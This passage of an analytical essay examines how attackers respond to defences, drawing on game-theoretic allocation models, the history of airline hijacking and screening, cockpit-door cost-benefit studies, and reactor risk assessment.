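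The attacker's effort rises at first because he gains more from trying harder once better protection has cut his chances. At d = 1, he is already 90 percent likely to succeed, so extra effort would gain him little. His effort peaks at d = 25, where it equals the defender's. Beyond that, it falls because each unit of effort adds too little to his chance of success to be worthwhile. His chance of success keeps falling even while his effort is rising, so in this example his response offsets only part of the benefit of protection.

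The elasticities differ even where the two curves agree. At d = 81, both curves give the attacker a 10 percent chance of success, but one percent more protection would cut that chance by about 0.9 percent if effort stayed at 9 and by about 4.5 percent if the attacker responded. At d = 1, where the curves also agree, the elasticity is 0.1 with fixed effort and only about 0.06 with the response. An analyst who assumes fixed effort can estimate the present risk correctly at d = 81 and still understate the effect of more spending by a factor of five.

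Zhuang and Bier divide the effect of protection into two parts:

change in success from one more unit of defence = direct effect + (effect of effort on success × change in effort).

The direct effect of more defence is always to lower the attacker's chance of success, but his response can raise or lower it. In the example above, at d = 4, one more unit of defence directly lowers his chance by about 4 percentage points, and his extra effort raises it by about 1.5. At d = 81, the direct reduction is only about 0.1 points, but the attacker also reduces his effort, which lowers his chance by a further 0.4 points, or about four-fifths of the total return.

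They use a more general success probability, a/(10(a+d+c)), where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending on protection, and c is the security that the target has before anyone spends money on it. The attacker's response depends on how much he values success. If success is worth less than 10c to him, he never attacks, and any money spent on protection is wasted. Between 10c and 40c, his effort falls from the first unit of protection onwards, so his response raises the return on protection from the start. Above 40c, his effort first rises and then falls. With c = 1 and a prize of 500, for example, his effort is about 6 against an unprotected target, peaks at 12.5 when the defender spends 11.5, and reaches zero when she spends 49.

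A defender who can stop attacks altogether may still prefer not to. If a successful attack on that target would also cost the defender 500, she does best to spend 11.5, the level at which the attacker tries hardest. Her expected loss is then 25, so her spending and expected loss total 36.5, compared with 49 for a defence strong enough to make him quit.

These results depend on Zhuang and Bier's assumptions that each further unit of effort or defence achieves less than the last, that enough defence could push the attacker's chance of success towards zero, and that each side knows what the other wants and how well its methods work. They also assume that the attacker sees the defences before he chooses his effort. In a second version of the model, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and the first costs almost nothing. The attacker's effort then shrinks as defence grows but never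 reaches zero. Complete deterrence therefore requires even a minimal attack to have a real cost. Zhuang and Bier say that defenders would find many of the model's quantities hard to estimate, and they offer the model for qualitative insight rather than for setting budgets.

### Concentrating against chance, spreading against strategy

An attacker looks for the weakest point, so a defender may need to distribute the same budget differently. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare sites that face random harm with sites that face an opponent. They assume that each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. The best policy against chance is then to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

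An invented example shows why. An incident would cause damage of 12 at site A and 10 at site B. The defender has two units of protection, each of which reduces the damage by 4 at A or by 2 at B.

| Policy | Loss if chance picks either site equally | Loss if an attacker picks the site |
|---|---|---|
| Both units at A | 7 | 10 |
| One unit at each | 8 | 8 |

If chance picks the site, both units of money should go to A, where each prevents twice as much damage as it would at B. But an attacker could then do 10 units of damage at B. Spending one unit at each site limits him to 8 at either, and no other split limits him to less. Golany and colleagues add that the common practice of dividing money proportionally matches neither policy.

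The contrast depends on assuming constant effects. On the two railway routes, where each further unit achieved less than the last, an even split was also the better policy against accidents. A defender should spread money against accidents when returns at each site diminish quickly enough, but she has to spread it among the worst sites against an attacker who can see the defences, however quickly returns diminish.

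The political scientist Robert Powell developed a widely used version of this reasoning. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), he studies a defender who must divide a fixed amount of protection between sites before a terrorist chooses one. As Mathews and Lowenberg explain, more protection at one site lowers the expected loss there and raises it at the others, because attacks on them become more likely. Powell's solution is to make the worst attack as mild as possible. The defender can spend on the site with the largest expected loss until it is no worse than the second, then on both until they are no worse than the third, and so on until the money runs out, leaving nothing for sites further down the list.

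In an earlier manuscript, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell applied the argument to the Department of Homeland Security, which said that it allocated resources according to risk. He argued that its method did not treat terrorists as fully strategic, and that this could lead to a significant misallocation of defences. If an officer ranks sites by their present risk and spends accordingly, the spending will change the ranking.

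Powell's published model also includes measures that protect every site if they succeed, such as border defence, intelligence and operations against terrorist groups. An attacker can't avoid these by choosing a different building, which is how displacement weakens guards and barriers. Other kinds of displacement are still possible, since a group that can't get its members across a border may recruit people who already live in the country.

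Some spending works against both kinds of hazard. Powell's example is public health, which faces both biological attacks and natural outbreaks of new diseases. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, likewise let a defender choose protection against disasters, terrorism or both. If a hospital improves its capacity to treat infections, the benefit against natural outbreaks remains even if terrorists switch to explosives. An estimate from past epidemics would carry over to that benefit but might badly overstate the benefit against terrorism.

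The defender also needs to know what the attacker wants. In Mathews and Lowenberg's model, a government that knows which of two targets a terrorist values more should protect that one better, even if the government values the other more. If the government is unsure of the terrorist's preferences, its best choice may be to leave a target completely undefended, even though he might attack it. With accidents, the defender can set priorities based on her own losses and how often accidents have happened.

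### Attackers who only sometimes respond

Critics of these models object that real terrorists don't study every target and calculate the best attack. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) tests how much this matters. In its model, the attacker may be strategic. If he is, he sees the defences and strikes where he expects to do the most damage. Otherwise, he ignores the defences and chooses targets according to fixed probabilities that the defender knows.

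They apply the model to 47 American urban areas and the $675 million in federal security grants that these areas received in 2004. They measure each area's value by an earlier estimate of expected property losses from terrorism, which ranges from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno, California. In one version of the model, every $100 million spent on a city reduces an attack's chance of success by 63 percent.

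Suppose that an attacker who ignores the defences would strike New York or Chicago with equal probability. A defender who plans only for him should spend the entire budget on those two cities, about $400 million on New York and $273 million on Chicago. A defender who expects a strategic attacker should spread the money over six cities, with about $298 million for New York, $171 million for Chicago, and smaller amounts for San Francisco, Washington, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. These are the losses to expect from an attack under each plan:

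| Plan | Strategic attacker | Attacker who ignores defences |
|---|---|---|
| Two cities | $57 million | $7.5 million |
| Six cities | $21 million | $21 million |

The two-city plan leaves San Francisco undefended, and a strategic attacker would attack it. If the defender wrongly expects the attacker to ignore the defences, she loses an extra $36 million. If she wrongly expects him to be strategic, she loses about $13 million. The six-city plan is therefore better unless the chance that the attacker ignores the defences exceeds about 73 percent. In Shan and Zhuang's other versions with the same budget, the threshold is higher. It stays above 58 percent when they vary the budget from nothing to $2 billion, though they acknowledge that it can drop below 50 percent in extreme cases.

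The actual grants were spread much more evenly than in either plan. New York received $47 million and Fresno $7 million. On the model's assumptions, an attacker who saw those figures could expect to do about $258 million of damage in New York. The grants also paid for emergency response, which the model leaves out, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials who awarded them.

Shan and Zhuang's result is good evidence that a defender can sensibly plan for a perfectly rational attacker without being sure the attacker is one. But they assume that the attacker and defender put the same value on every city and that the defender keeps nothing secret. They also fix the total probability of an attack, so nobody is deterred. Their thresholds therefore apply to where a budget should be spent, and can't be used to estimate how much a larger budget would reduce the number of attacks.

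### What the attacker can see

The attacker in the railway example could compare the two routes. If he can't tell which one the company has protected, he has to guess, and one unit on one route reduces the expected damage to 13.7, the same as for accidents. Secrecy therefore restores the return lost to displacement. It is most useful when protection can't be divided, as with a single guard. If the company can split the unit, it does better to put half on each route, even if the attacker can see the protection.

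Secrecy can also prevent deterrence. Zhuang and Bier compare an attacker who sees the defences before choosing his effort with one who doesn't. In one of their cases, a successful attack is worth 25 to the attacker and is a loss of 500 to the defender. If he can see her spending, she spends 1.5 units and he doesn't attack. If he can't, their formulas imply that she spends about 1.3, he makes a small attack, and she expects to lose about 2.4. Visible spending commits her to the 1.5 units. Without that commitment, he can't count on her spending that much, because he knows she would be tempted to save the money if she expected him to stay away.

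Zhuang and Bier conclude that the defender should generally advertise her defences, provided the attacker has only one best response to them. But in later work, Mathews and Lowenberg cite models, some by Zhuang and Bier, in which secrecy can be better because neither side knows the other's abilities, and Hausken and colleagues find that whether each side prefers to move first, second or at the same time depends on the circumstances.

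Spending can also reveal where a defender is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows which sites are most vulnerable and an attacker who doesn't. The defender must protect the sites before the attacker chooses one. Spending more on a weak site makes it safer but may also draw the attacker's attention to it.

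A defender can sometimes reveal how much protection she has but hide where it is. Suppose the railway has one guard, worth one unit of protection, and announces that he will be on one of the two routes but not which. The attacker now expects to do 13.7 units of damage on either route. If he attacks only when he expects to do at least 14, the guard deters him. If he can find out where the guard is, he takes the other route and does 20. The ICAO rules requiring states to vary the timing and place of security measures follow the same logic, but they work only while attackers can't predict the pattern. An attacker who can watch the routes for a month, or easily send someone to test them, may work it out.

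## What did airport screening and locked cockpit doors do to attacks on airliners?

Airliners are vulnerable to hijackers as well as accidents, so the history of aviation also shows how attackers responded to new defences. Early in 1973 the United States began to search every airline passenger, and hijackings from its airports almost stopped. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the searches caused and how many attackers turned to other kinds of violence instead.

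### The hijacking wave

The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner was on 1 May 1961, when a hijacker forced a flight from Miami to Key West to go to Cuba. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), counted seven more by the end of 1967, and then 124 from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts. Hijackings also rose in the rest of the world, from 19 in 1961-1967 to 174 in 1968-1972.

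Most of the early American hijackers wanted a free flight to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to escape prosecution. The share trying to get there fell from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972, partly because news had spread of how Cuba treated hijackers. Others now wanted money. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper collected $200,000 in ransom and parachuted from a Boeing 727, and the police never found him. Seventeen people copied him, and all failed. A modification to the 727 and the DC-9, the aircraft they had jumped from, then prevented the rear doors from opening in flight.

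Koerner writes in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that in 1972 a passenger could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass. The government had put armed marshals on some flights in 1970, and early in 1972 the FAA told airlines to screen everyone. But according to a National Academies history, airlines could choose the method, and one option was just to compare passengers with a behavioural profile of past hijackers.

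From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage electronically for weapons. In February the FAA required police officers at every checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Hijackers targeted one American airliner in 1973 and ten more by September 1976.

### How many hijackings did screening prevent?

Hijackings fell in other countries too, from about 35 a year in 1968–72 to about 15 a year afterwards, so some of the American fall might have happened anyway. If American hijackings had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 40 between January 1973 and September 1976 instead of 11. This comparison may understate the effect of screening because other countries were also starting to install metal detectors.

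Landes made a more elaborate estimate. Using data up to the end of 1972, he related the frequency of hijackings to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then projected hijackings forward, assuming that compulsory screening never began and that the chance of arrest stayed at its 1972 level. His conclusion gives 41 to 67 additional hijackings, but his detailed results give 41 to 60, and his cost figures match that range, so the 67 may be a misprint. By the detailed results, the 1973 measures prevented about 80 to 85 percent of the hijackings that would otherwise have occurred.

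Landes tested the view that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway, using the number of foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that if the fad had been half as strong in 1968–72, there would have been about 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings, while raising the average chance of arrest from 45 to 80 percent would have prevented 68 to 78. He also found that American arrests and sentences had no significant relation to hijackings abroad, which suggests that the arrests and sentences did not just coincide with the end of a worldwide fad.

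His figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity of risk with respect to spending. Federal spending on aviation security averaged $28 million a year in the two years before screening became compulsory. Afterwards, federal spending and the cost of screening together came to about $84 million a year. If tripling the budget cut hijackings by 79 to 85 percent, the elasticity was between 1.4 and 1.7, so doubling the budget would have cut them by well over half. But this estimate leaves out whatever airlines spent on security before 1973, and it attributes the effect of the agreement with Cuba, which cost very little, to the spending.

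Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, studied 826 attempts around the world from 1947 to 1985. They used a hazard model, which estimates how quickly the next attempt follows the last one. The rate can vary with the policies in force, the hijacker's motive, the year and the success of recent hijackings. A coefficient β multiplies the rate by e^β. For flights from American airports, the coefficient for the measures of early 1973 was −1.598, and e^−1.598 is about 0.20, so the rate of attempts fell by about 80 percent. These are the results for four overlapping groups of hijackings, with ranges calculated from the reported standard errors:

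| Hijackings | Attempts | Coefficient | Change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other airports | 556 | −0.653 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −0.996 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

The 80 percent is close to Landes's figure, but the two studies aren't independent because they draw on much of the same history. Dugan and colleagues call their variable "metal detectors", but it also covers the police at checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba, because the three measures came too close together for their effects to be separated. The model also assumes that hijacking would otherwise have kept growing by about 8 percent a year. If the wave was already fading, the model overstates the measures' effect. However, when Dugan and colleagues moved the starting date later,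 the effect was no longer significant, which is some evidence that it dates from early 1973.

The 1972 rule, which let airlines choose how to screen, did much less. The model's estimated rate of hijacking attempts from American airports roughly doubled after it. D. B. Cooper's imitators were active that year, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase, but it didn't prevent it. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers could notice metal detectors and police more easily than the screening airlines chose under the 1972 rule.

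Hijackers also failed more often. In a second model, the chance that an attempt from an American airport would succeed fell from 0.30 to 0.05 after the measures of 1973. If attempts fell by 80 percent and the success rate fell to a sixth, successful hijackings fell by about 97 percent. The fall in attempts may reflect the direct effect of protection as well as deterrence, because the FAA counted only hijackers who got past the security gate. Arresting a would-be hijacker with a gun at the checkpoint therefore lowered the count just as deterring him would have.

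Preventing one successful hijacking may also have prevented others. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after several successes close together. They also cite Holden's 1986 estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts. If that estimate is right and 30 percent of attempts succeed, each success leads on average to 0.6 further successes, those lead to 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1.5. If only 5 percent succeed, the total is about 0.1. Accident prevention has no equivalent benefit, because a fatigue crack in one aircraft doesn't cause cracks in others.

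### Did the measures affect terrorists?

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced hijackings by people who wanted money or transport, but not hijackings by terrorists. Their best estimate for terrorist hijackings is a fall of 47 percent, but the data are compatible with both no effect and a 76 percent fall. The estimate narrowly misses statistical significance on the test they used. If the measures had done nothing, chance would produce a result this strong about 6 percent of the time, and their cut-off was 5 percent.

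Showing that terrorists responded less than other hijackers requires comparing the two estimates directly. The coefficients differ by 0.352, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.410² + 0.184²), or about 0.449. This gives z = 0.78, below the value of about 2 usually needed for statistical significance. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the support for their hypothesis is weak.

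Where the hijackings began could explain the remaining gap. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, and airports elsewhere installed metal detectors later and more gradually. The coefficient for terrorist hijackings (−0.644) is almost the same as the coefficient for all hijackings from foreign airports (−0.653). Terrorists may therefore have responded to screening as much as other hijackers did, but mostly used airports that did not yet have it.

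### Where the attackers went

A man who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba will probably give up altogether if he gives up hijacking, because other attacks, such as kidnapping a diplomat, wouldn't get him there. But a terrorist group that wants hostages and publicity can switch to those attacks. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such switching in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They tested whether those counts shifted when a new policy began, using a method that allows each type of attack to depend on recent attacks of other types.

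They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, describes other complex attacks as replacing hijackings one for one. If that is right and every attack did equal harm, the offset would be 1.

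Lum, Kennedy and Sherley wrote the review *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006) for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assesses research on social policy. They found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with even moderate rigour. Their pooled results on airport security showed a fall of 6.3 hijackings per period and a rise of 6.8 in other attacks, both statistically significant. Their combined estimate for all outcomes was a fall of about 1, which was not significant.

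The pooled results are too crude to show that screening achieved nothing. Some studies counted attacks by month and others by quarter, so a change of 6.3 "per period" has no clear meaning. Some counted assassinations, while others counted any attack that killed someone, so the results could include the same murder twice. Lum and colleagues say that they pooled the numbers only for illustration. All but one of the airport security studies came from a small, overlapping group of authors who used versions of the same database. Counting incidents also gives the kidnapping of one person the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner.

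Terrorism was also changing in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports, so someone comparing attacks before and after 1973 could mistake a general increase in kidnapping for displacement. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, reduced this problem by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed the detectors. They found both displacement and its opposite, in which attacks of other kinds also fell after airports were protected. On its CrimeSolutions website, the US Justice Department rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but notes that the studies behind the rating did not cover measures introduced since 2001.

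The evidence that screening reduced hijackings is therefore much better than the evidence about its effect on terrorism as a whole. An elasticity of 1.4 or more may be reasonable for American hijackings in the 1970s, but it would be far too high for international terrorism if other attacks replaced hijackings nearly one for one.

### September 2001

For eight years from 1992, nobody hijacked a flight from an American airport. In July 2000 one man tried and failed. On 11 September 2001 nineteen men hijacked four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in Pennsylvania. They killed almost 3,000 people, as many as all international terrorist attacks killed from 1988 through 2000 (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019, *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*).

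The 9/11 hijackers used a new method that made several defences useless. Earlier hijackers needed the aircraft to land, so airlines trained crews to cooperate and leave the rest to negotiators. Screeners looked mainly for guns and bombs, and passengers could carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2004 that a computer profiling system had flagged more than half of the hijackers. The main consequence was that airlines held their checked luggage until they had boarded, a precaution that works against a bomber who wants to survive.

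The FAA counts a hijacking as successful only if the hijacker reaches his destination or escapes by parachute, and avoids immediate death or arrest. By that definition, as Dugan and colleagues point out, all four hijackings on September 11, 2001 failed. Measuring the return to screening by the number of hijackings, or by their success rate, would therefore largely miss the harm done that day. The harm done by a typical event varies for accidents too, but attackers deliberately try to increase it.

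It isn't clear that screening caused the change of method. The hijackers belonged to al-Qaeda, which wanted mass casualties and might have chosen this plan even if airports had allowed guns. But they had to plan around the checkpoints, and a rule written for earlier hijackers let them carry a usable weapon.

Passengers adapted faster than governments. People on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened in New York and attacked the hijackers, who crashed the plane before it reached Washington. Once passengers expected to die, they had no reason to cooperate, so the same method would probably have been much harder to use the following week, even without new security.

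### Locked cockpit doors

Governments still added a lot of security. The United States began to screen all checked luggage, searched passengers more thoroughly and put more marshals on flights. By April 2003, airliners also had to have cockpit doors that could withstand intruders and gunfire. Pilots lock the door in flight. In an emergency, crew can enter a code from the cabin, but someone in the cockpit can override it.

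On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. About ten minutes later, while the captain was trying to break down the door, it hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilot had briefly selected the same altitude several times while alone in the cockpit on the outbound flight that morning. His plan depended on the captain leaving the cockpit and on the locked door keeping him out.

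It had happened before, in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner waited until his co-pilot left the cockpit, locked the door and flew into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. Designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin, but a stronger door protects whoever is in the cockpit, including a suicidal pilot whose colleague is trying to get back in.

Pilots could crash airliners on purpose before 2001, so the door is not solely to blame for these deaths. In 1999 an EgyptAir flight fell into the Atlantic after a relief co-pilot, according to American investigators, put it into a dive. The captain got back to the controls but couldn't save the plane, and all 217 people on board died. Egypt disputed the finding and blamed a mechanical fault. The door can also protect a flight from one of its own pilots. In 2012 the co-pilot of an American JetBlue flight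 locked out a captain who was having a breakdown, and landed safely.

After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, with a cabin attendant coming in whenever a pilot left. In 2016 they let airlines decide after assessing the risk, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule the next year. One argument against the rule was that it kept the door open longer and gave more people access to the cockpit. Either choice protects against one kind of attacker, a pilot or someone from the cabin, partly by making an attack easier for the other, so a defender has to judge which is more likely.

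### What did a life saved cost?

Landes estimated that compulsory screening added $194 million to security costs from 1973 to September 1976, in 1974 dollars. This was $3.2 million to $9.3 million per hijacking prevented, depending on the forecast and on how much credit the agreement with Cuba deserves. Passengers paid about 26 cents each. For screening to be worthwhile, being hijacked would have to be as bad for the average victim as losing $77,000 to $219,000. Landes thought the costs were enormous for the number of hijackings prevented, even without counting the time passengers spent in queues. His estimate also left out the possibility of a hijacker flying into a skyscraper, which he had no reason to consider at the time.

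Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, compared two later measures in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008). Their calculation has the form

lives saved per year = attacks per year × deaths per attack × share of the risk removed.

They assumed that without stronger security, an attack like that of September 2001 would kill 3,000 people once every ten years, or 300 a year on average. They credited reinforced doors with saving 50 lives a year by removing about a sixth of this risk. The doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. They credited air marshals, who ride on only a small share of flights, with removing about a sixtieth of the risk, which would save five lives a year. The marshals cost $900 million a year, or $180 million per life saved. American regulators usually accept costs of up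 to about $10 million per life saved, so the doors easily meet that standard but the marshals don't.

The shares of risk removed are judgements, because there is no record from which to measure them. Stewart and Mueller assigned half the protection to other security measures and divided the rest equally among doors, marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew. They then reduced the marshals' share to account for flights without a marshal. The conclusion about marshals is still fairly robust, because they would have to remove 30 percent of the risk, instead of less than 2 percent, to bring the cost down to $10 million per life saved. The conclusion about doors depends more on how often attacks would occur. If they occurred once a century instead of once a decade, each life saved would cost $8 million.

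In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), Stewart and Mueller estimated how frequent attacks would have to be for each measure to pay for itself. A second barrier, which protects the cockpit while the door is open, would be worthwhile if there were one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals would be worthwhile only if there were more than two such attacks a year.

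Supporters of air marshals object that the marshals' main benefit is deterrence. An attacker doesn't know which flights have marshals, so a few of them might discourage attacks on all flights. If so, multiplying by the share of flights that carry marshals understates their value. But the size of this effect is unknown, and it would have to be very large to change the result.

If a terrorist who can't get into a cockpit bombs a train instead, the doors have saved fewer lives than the calculation implies. Gaibulloev and Sandler argue that governments rely too heavily on defences that deflect attacks and do too little to act against the groups themselves. But an attack on a train would rarely kill 3,000 people, so most of the benefit could remain even if every attack the doors prevented were replaced by one elsewhere.

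Screening checked luggage also reduced passenger numbers, by about 6 percent overall and about 9 percent on flights from the fifty busiest airports, according to Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*. They used the different dates on which American airports began screening to separate its effect from the general fall in flying after the attacks. Some of the missing passengers probably drove instead, which is more dangerous than flying, so the added risk of driving offset part of the safety gained from screening.

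### Deliberate acts as a share of airline deaths

In 2015 deliberate acts killed far more people on airliners than accidents did. Majumdar (2016), in *Deliberate acts cause more airline deaths*, reports a count by the news and data company Flightglobal of 161 deaths in accidents and 374 in two deliberate acts, which makes the deliberate share 70 percent. But single years vary too much to be a guide. These are the main deliberate acts from 2015 to 2024:

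| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Germanwings co-pilot, France, 2015 | 150 |
| Explosion on a Russian airliner, Egypt, 2015 | 224 |
| Missiles hit a Ukrainian airliner, Iran, 2020 | 176 |
| Apparent missile strike on an Azerbaijani airliner, 2024 | 38 |
| Total | 588 |

Calculating the four events' share of all airline deaths requires a total, but published totals treat deliberate acts inconsistently. FlightGlobal's (2025) annual figures add up to 2,521 deaths for the decade. According to a footnote, they include deliberate acts, but the figure for 2015 is only 176, so it can't include the 374 people killed in deliberate acts that year. Adding those deaths brings the total to about 2,900, of which the four events caused 20 percent. If the China Eastern crash of 2022 was also deliberate, as American officials reportedly believed, the share is 25 percent.

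IATA (2025) classifies losses in conflict zones as security events and excludes them from its accident figures. According to Skift, a travel news site, IATA's total of 244 deaths for 2024 omits the 38 on the Azerbaijani airliner. Cirium's *Airline Safety Review 2024* (2025) gives 275 for the same year and FlightGlobal gives 333. Excluding shootdowns is right when estimating the return to accident prevention, but it understates the risk of flying for passengers.

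The share of airline deaths caused by deliberate acts can rise without security getting worse, simply because accidents become rarer. Hayes, in *Flying safer than ever*, reports that the number of accidents in which passengers die has halved each decade for the past three decades. Suppose accidents kill 900 people a year and deliberate acts kill 100. If accident deaths halve every decade and deliberate deaths don't change, the deliberate share rises from 10 percent to 18 percent after ten years and 31 percent after twenty.

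In recent years, the share of deaths that were deliberate rose both because accidents fell and because deliberate deaths increased. The Wall Street Journal's *Missiles Are Now Biggest Killer of Fliers* (2024) reports more than 500 deaths from shootdowns since 2014, including 298 on a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine that year, and no fatal shootdowns of scheduled passenger flights in the ten years before. The worst deliberate acts of that earlier decade were the bombings of two Russian airliners in 2004, which killed about 90 people, and the Mozambican crash.

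Over a longer period there is no steady increase. In the 1980s, bombings of Air India, Pan Am and UTA flights and shootdowns of Korean Air and Iran Air flights killed more than 1,300 people, over twice the total for 2015–2024. Accidents also killed many more people then, so attacks may have caused a larger or smaller share of deaths than they do now. Bombings of airliners have since become rare, which is consistent with a large benefit from screening luggage, but the groups and governments behind the attacks also changed.

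Deliberate acts caused either most of the passenger deaths in 2025 or very few, depending on the cause of one Air India crash. 256 Business News' *How a single Air India crash skewed 2025 aviation fatality figures* (2025) cites Cirium data in which that crash accounts for more than 60 percent of the year's 362 passenger deaths. AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost* lists it as a possible pilot suicide, but the investigation was still going on and had not established that.

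Not all of these deaths were caused by people trying to defeat aviation security. Iran said that its air defences had mistaken the Ukrainian airliner for a hostile target, and the Azerbaijani one also appears to have been hit by mistake. For the airline, a missile crew's error is closer to an accident than to a hijacking, and the best protection is to avoid the airspace. The Germanwings co-pilot did exploit a defence, the locked cockpit door, but he was already inside the cockpit. Of the four events, only the explosion over Egypt, which Russia attributed to a bomb, fits the usual picture of an outsider getting past airport security. It caused about 8 percent of the decade's deaths.

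## Can the method that measures reactor failures also measure sabotage?

Hijackings were common enough around 1970 for researchers to count them before and after a new defence. Nobody has caused a meltdown by attacking a nuclear power plant, and accidental meltdowns are too rare for a count to show how safe any one reactor is. Nuclear engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators into an estimate of the chance of disaster. They can check the estimate for accidents against operating records. The method can also identify what a saboteur would have to destroy, but analysts disagree about whether it can estimate how likely someone is to attempt sabotage or to succeed.

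### A reactor event tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep cooling it, and most pumps need electricity. In this simplified example with invented numbers, a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps alone, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If both fail, batteries keep some cooling going for a few hours. One time in five, nobody restores power before the batteries run out, and the fuel melts.

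If the two diesels fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands. The chance of a meltdown along this path is then

1/20 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

A full assessment adds up a very large number of such paths.

The second diesel makes the plant 100 times safer by this calculation, but only if nothing disables both diesels at once. Suppose one diesel failure in 20 has a cause that also stops the other, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both. The two then fail together about once in every 1,700 times they are needed, and a meltdown is six times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima in Japan left only one of the site's 13 emergency diesels able to supply power. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they use records from many plants to estimate how often most kinds occur.

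The first large study of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the physicist Norman Rasmussen led for the American government. It put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, but an accident so soon made people doubt its overall estimate.

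### Checking the tree against operating data

Engineers can test an event tree without waiting for a meltdown, because plants often go part of the way along one of its paths. These events are called accident precursors. In the example, if the grid fails and one diesel doesn't start, the chance of a meltdown is then 1/100 × 1/5, or one in 500. The tree also implies that a fleet of 100 reactors should have such an event about once every ten years. If the plants report one every year, the tree's estimate is too low.

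The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began collecting precursors soon after Three Mile Island. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka published the first results, for 1969–1979. They estimated the probability that each event would have led to a meltdown, added these up and divided by the years of reactor operation. The result was between one in 590 and one in 220 per reactor per year, at least 30 times Rasmussen's figure. The industry argued that this was much too high. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, although even the lower rate would imply about seven. Either the estimate was too high or the plants have become much safer.

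Precursors can also reveal dangers that an assessment has missed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the chance of a meltdown at the plant in the previous year had been about 6 in 1,000.

Unplanned outages provide more data, because every sudden shutdown is the first step of an event tree. *Learning by Accident?* (1996), by the economists Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, reported that the risk of an unplanned outage at American plants fell after Three Mile Island. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. If everything else in an event tree stays the same, reducing shutdowns to a seventh also reduces the risk from accidents that begin with a shutdown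 to a seventh.

These figures don't give an elasticity of risk. After the accident, the NRC imposed new requirements, the industry set up its own inspection body, and operators got better training, at about the same time. Outages also cost a plant money, so owners had a reason to prevent them even where safety was not at stake. A manager could even reduce outages by keeping a reactor running when he should shut it down. But the number of precursors would probably rise if many managers did that, so each record is a partial check on the other.

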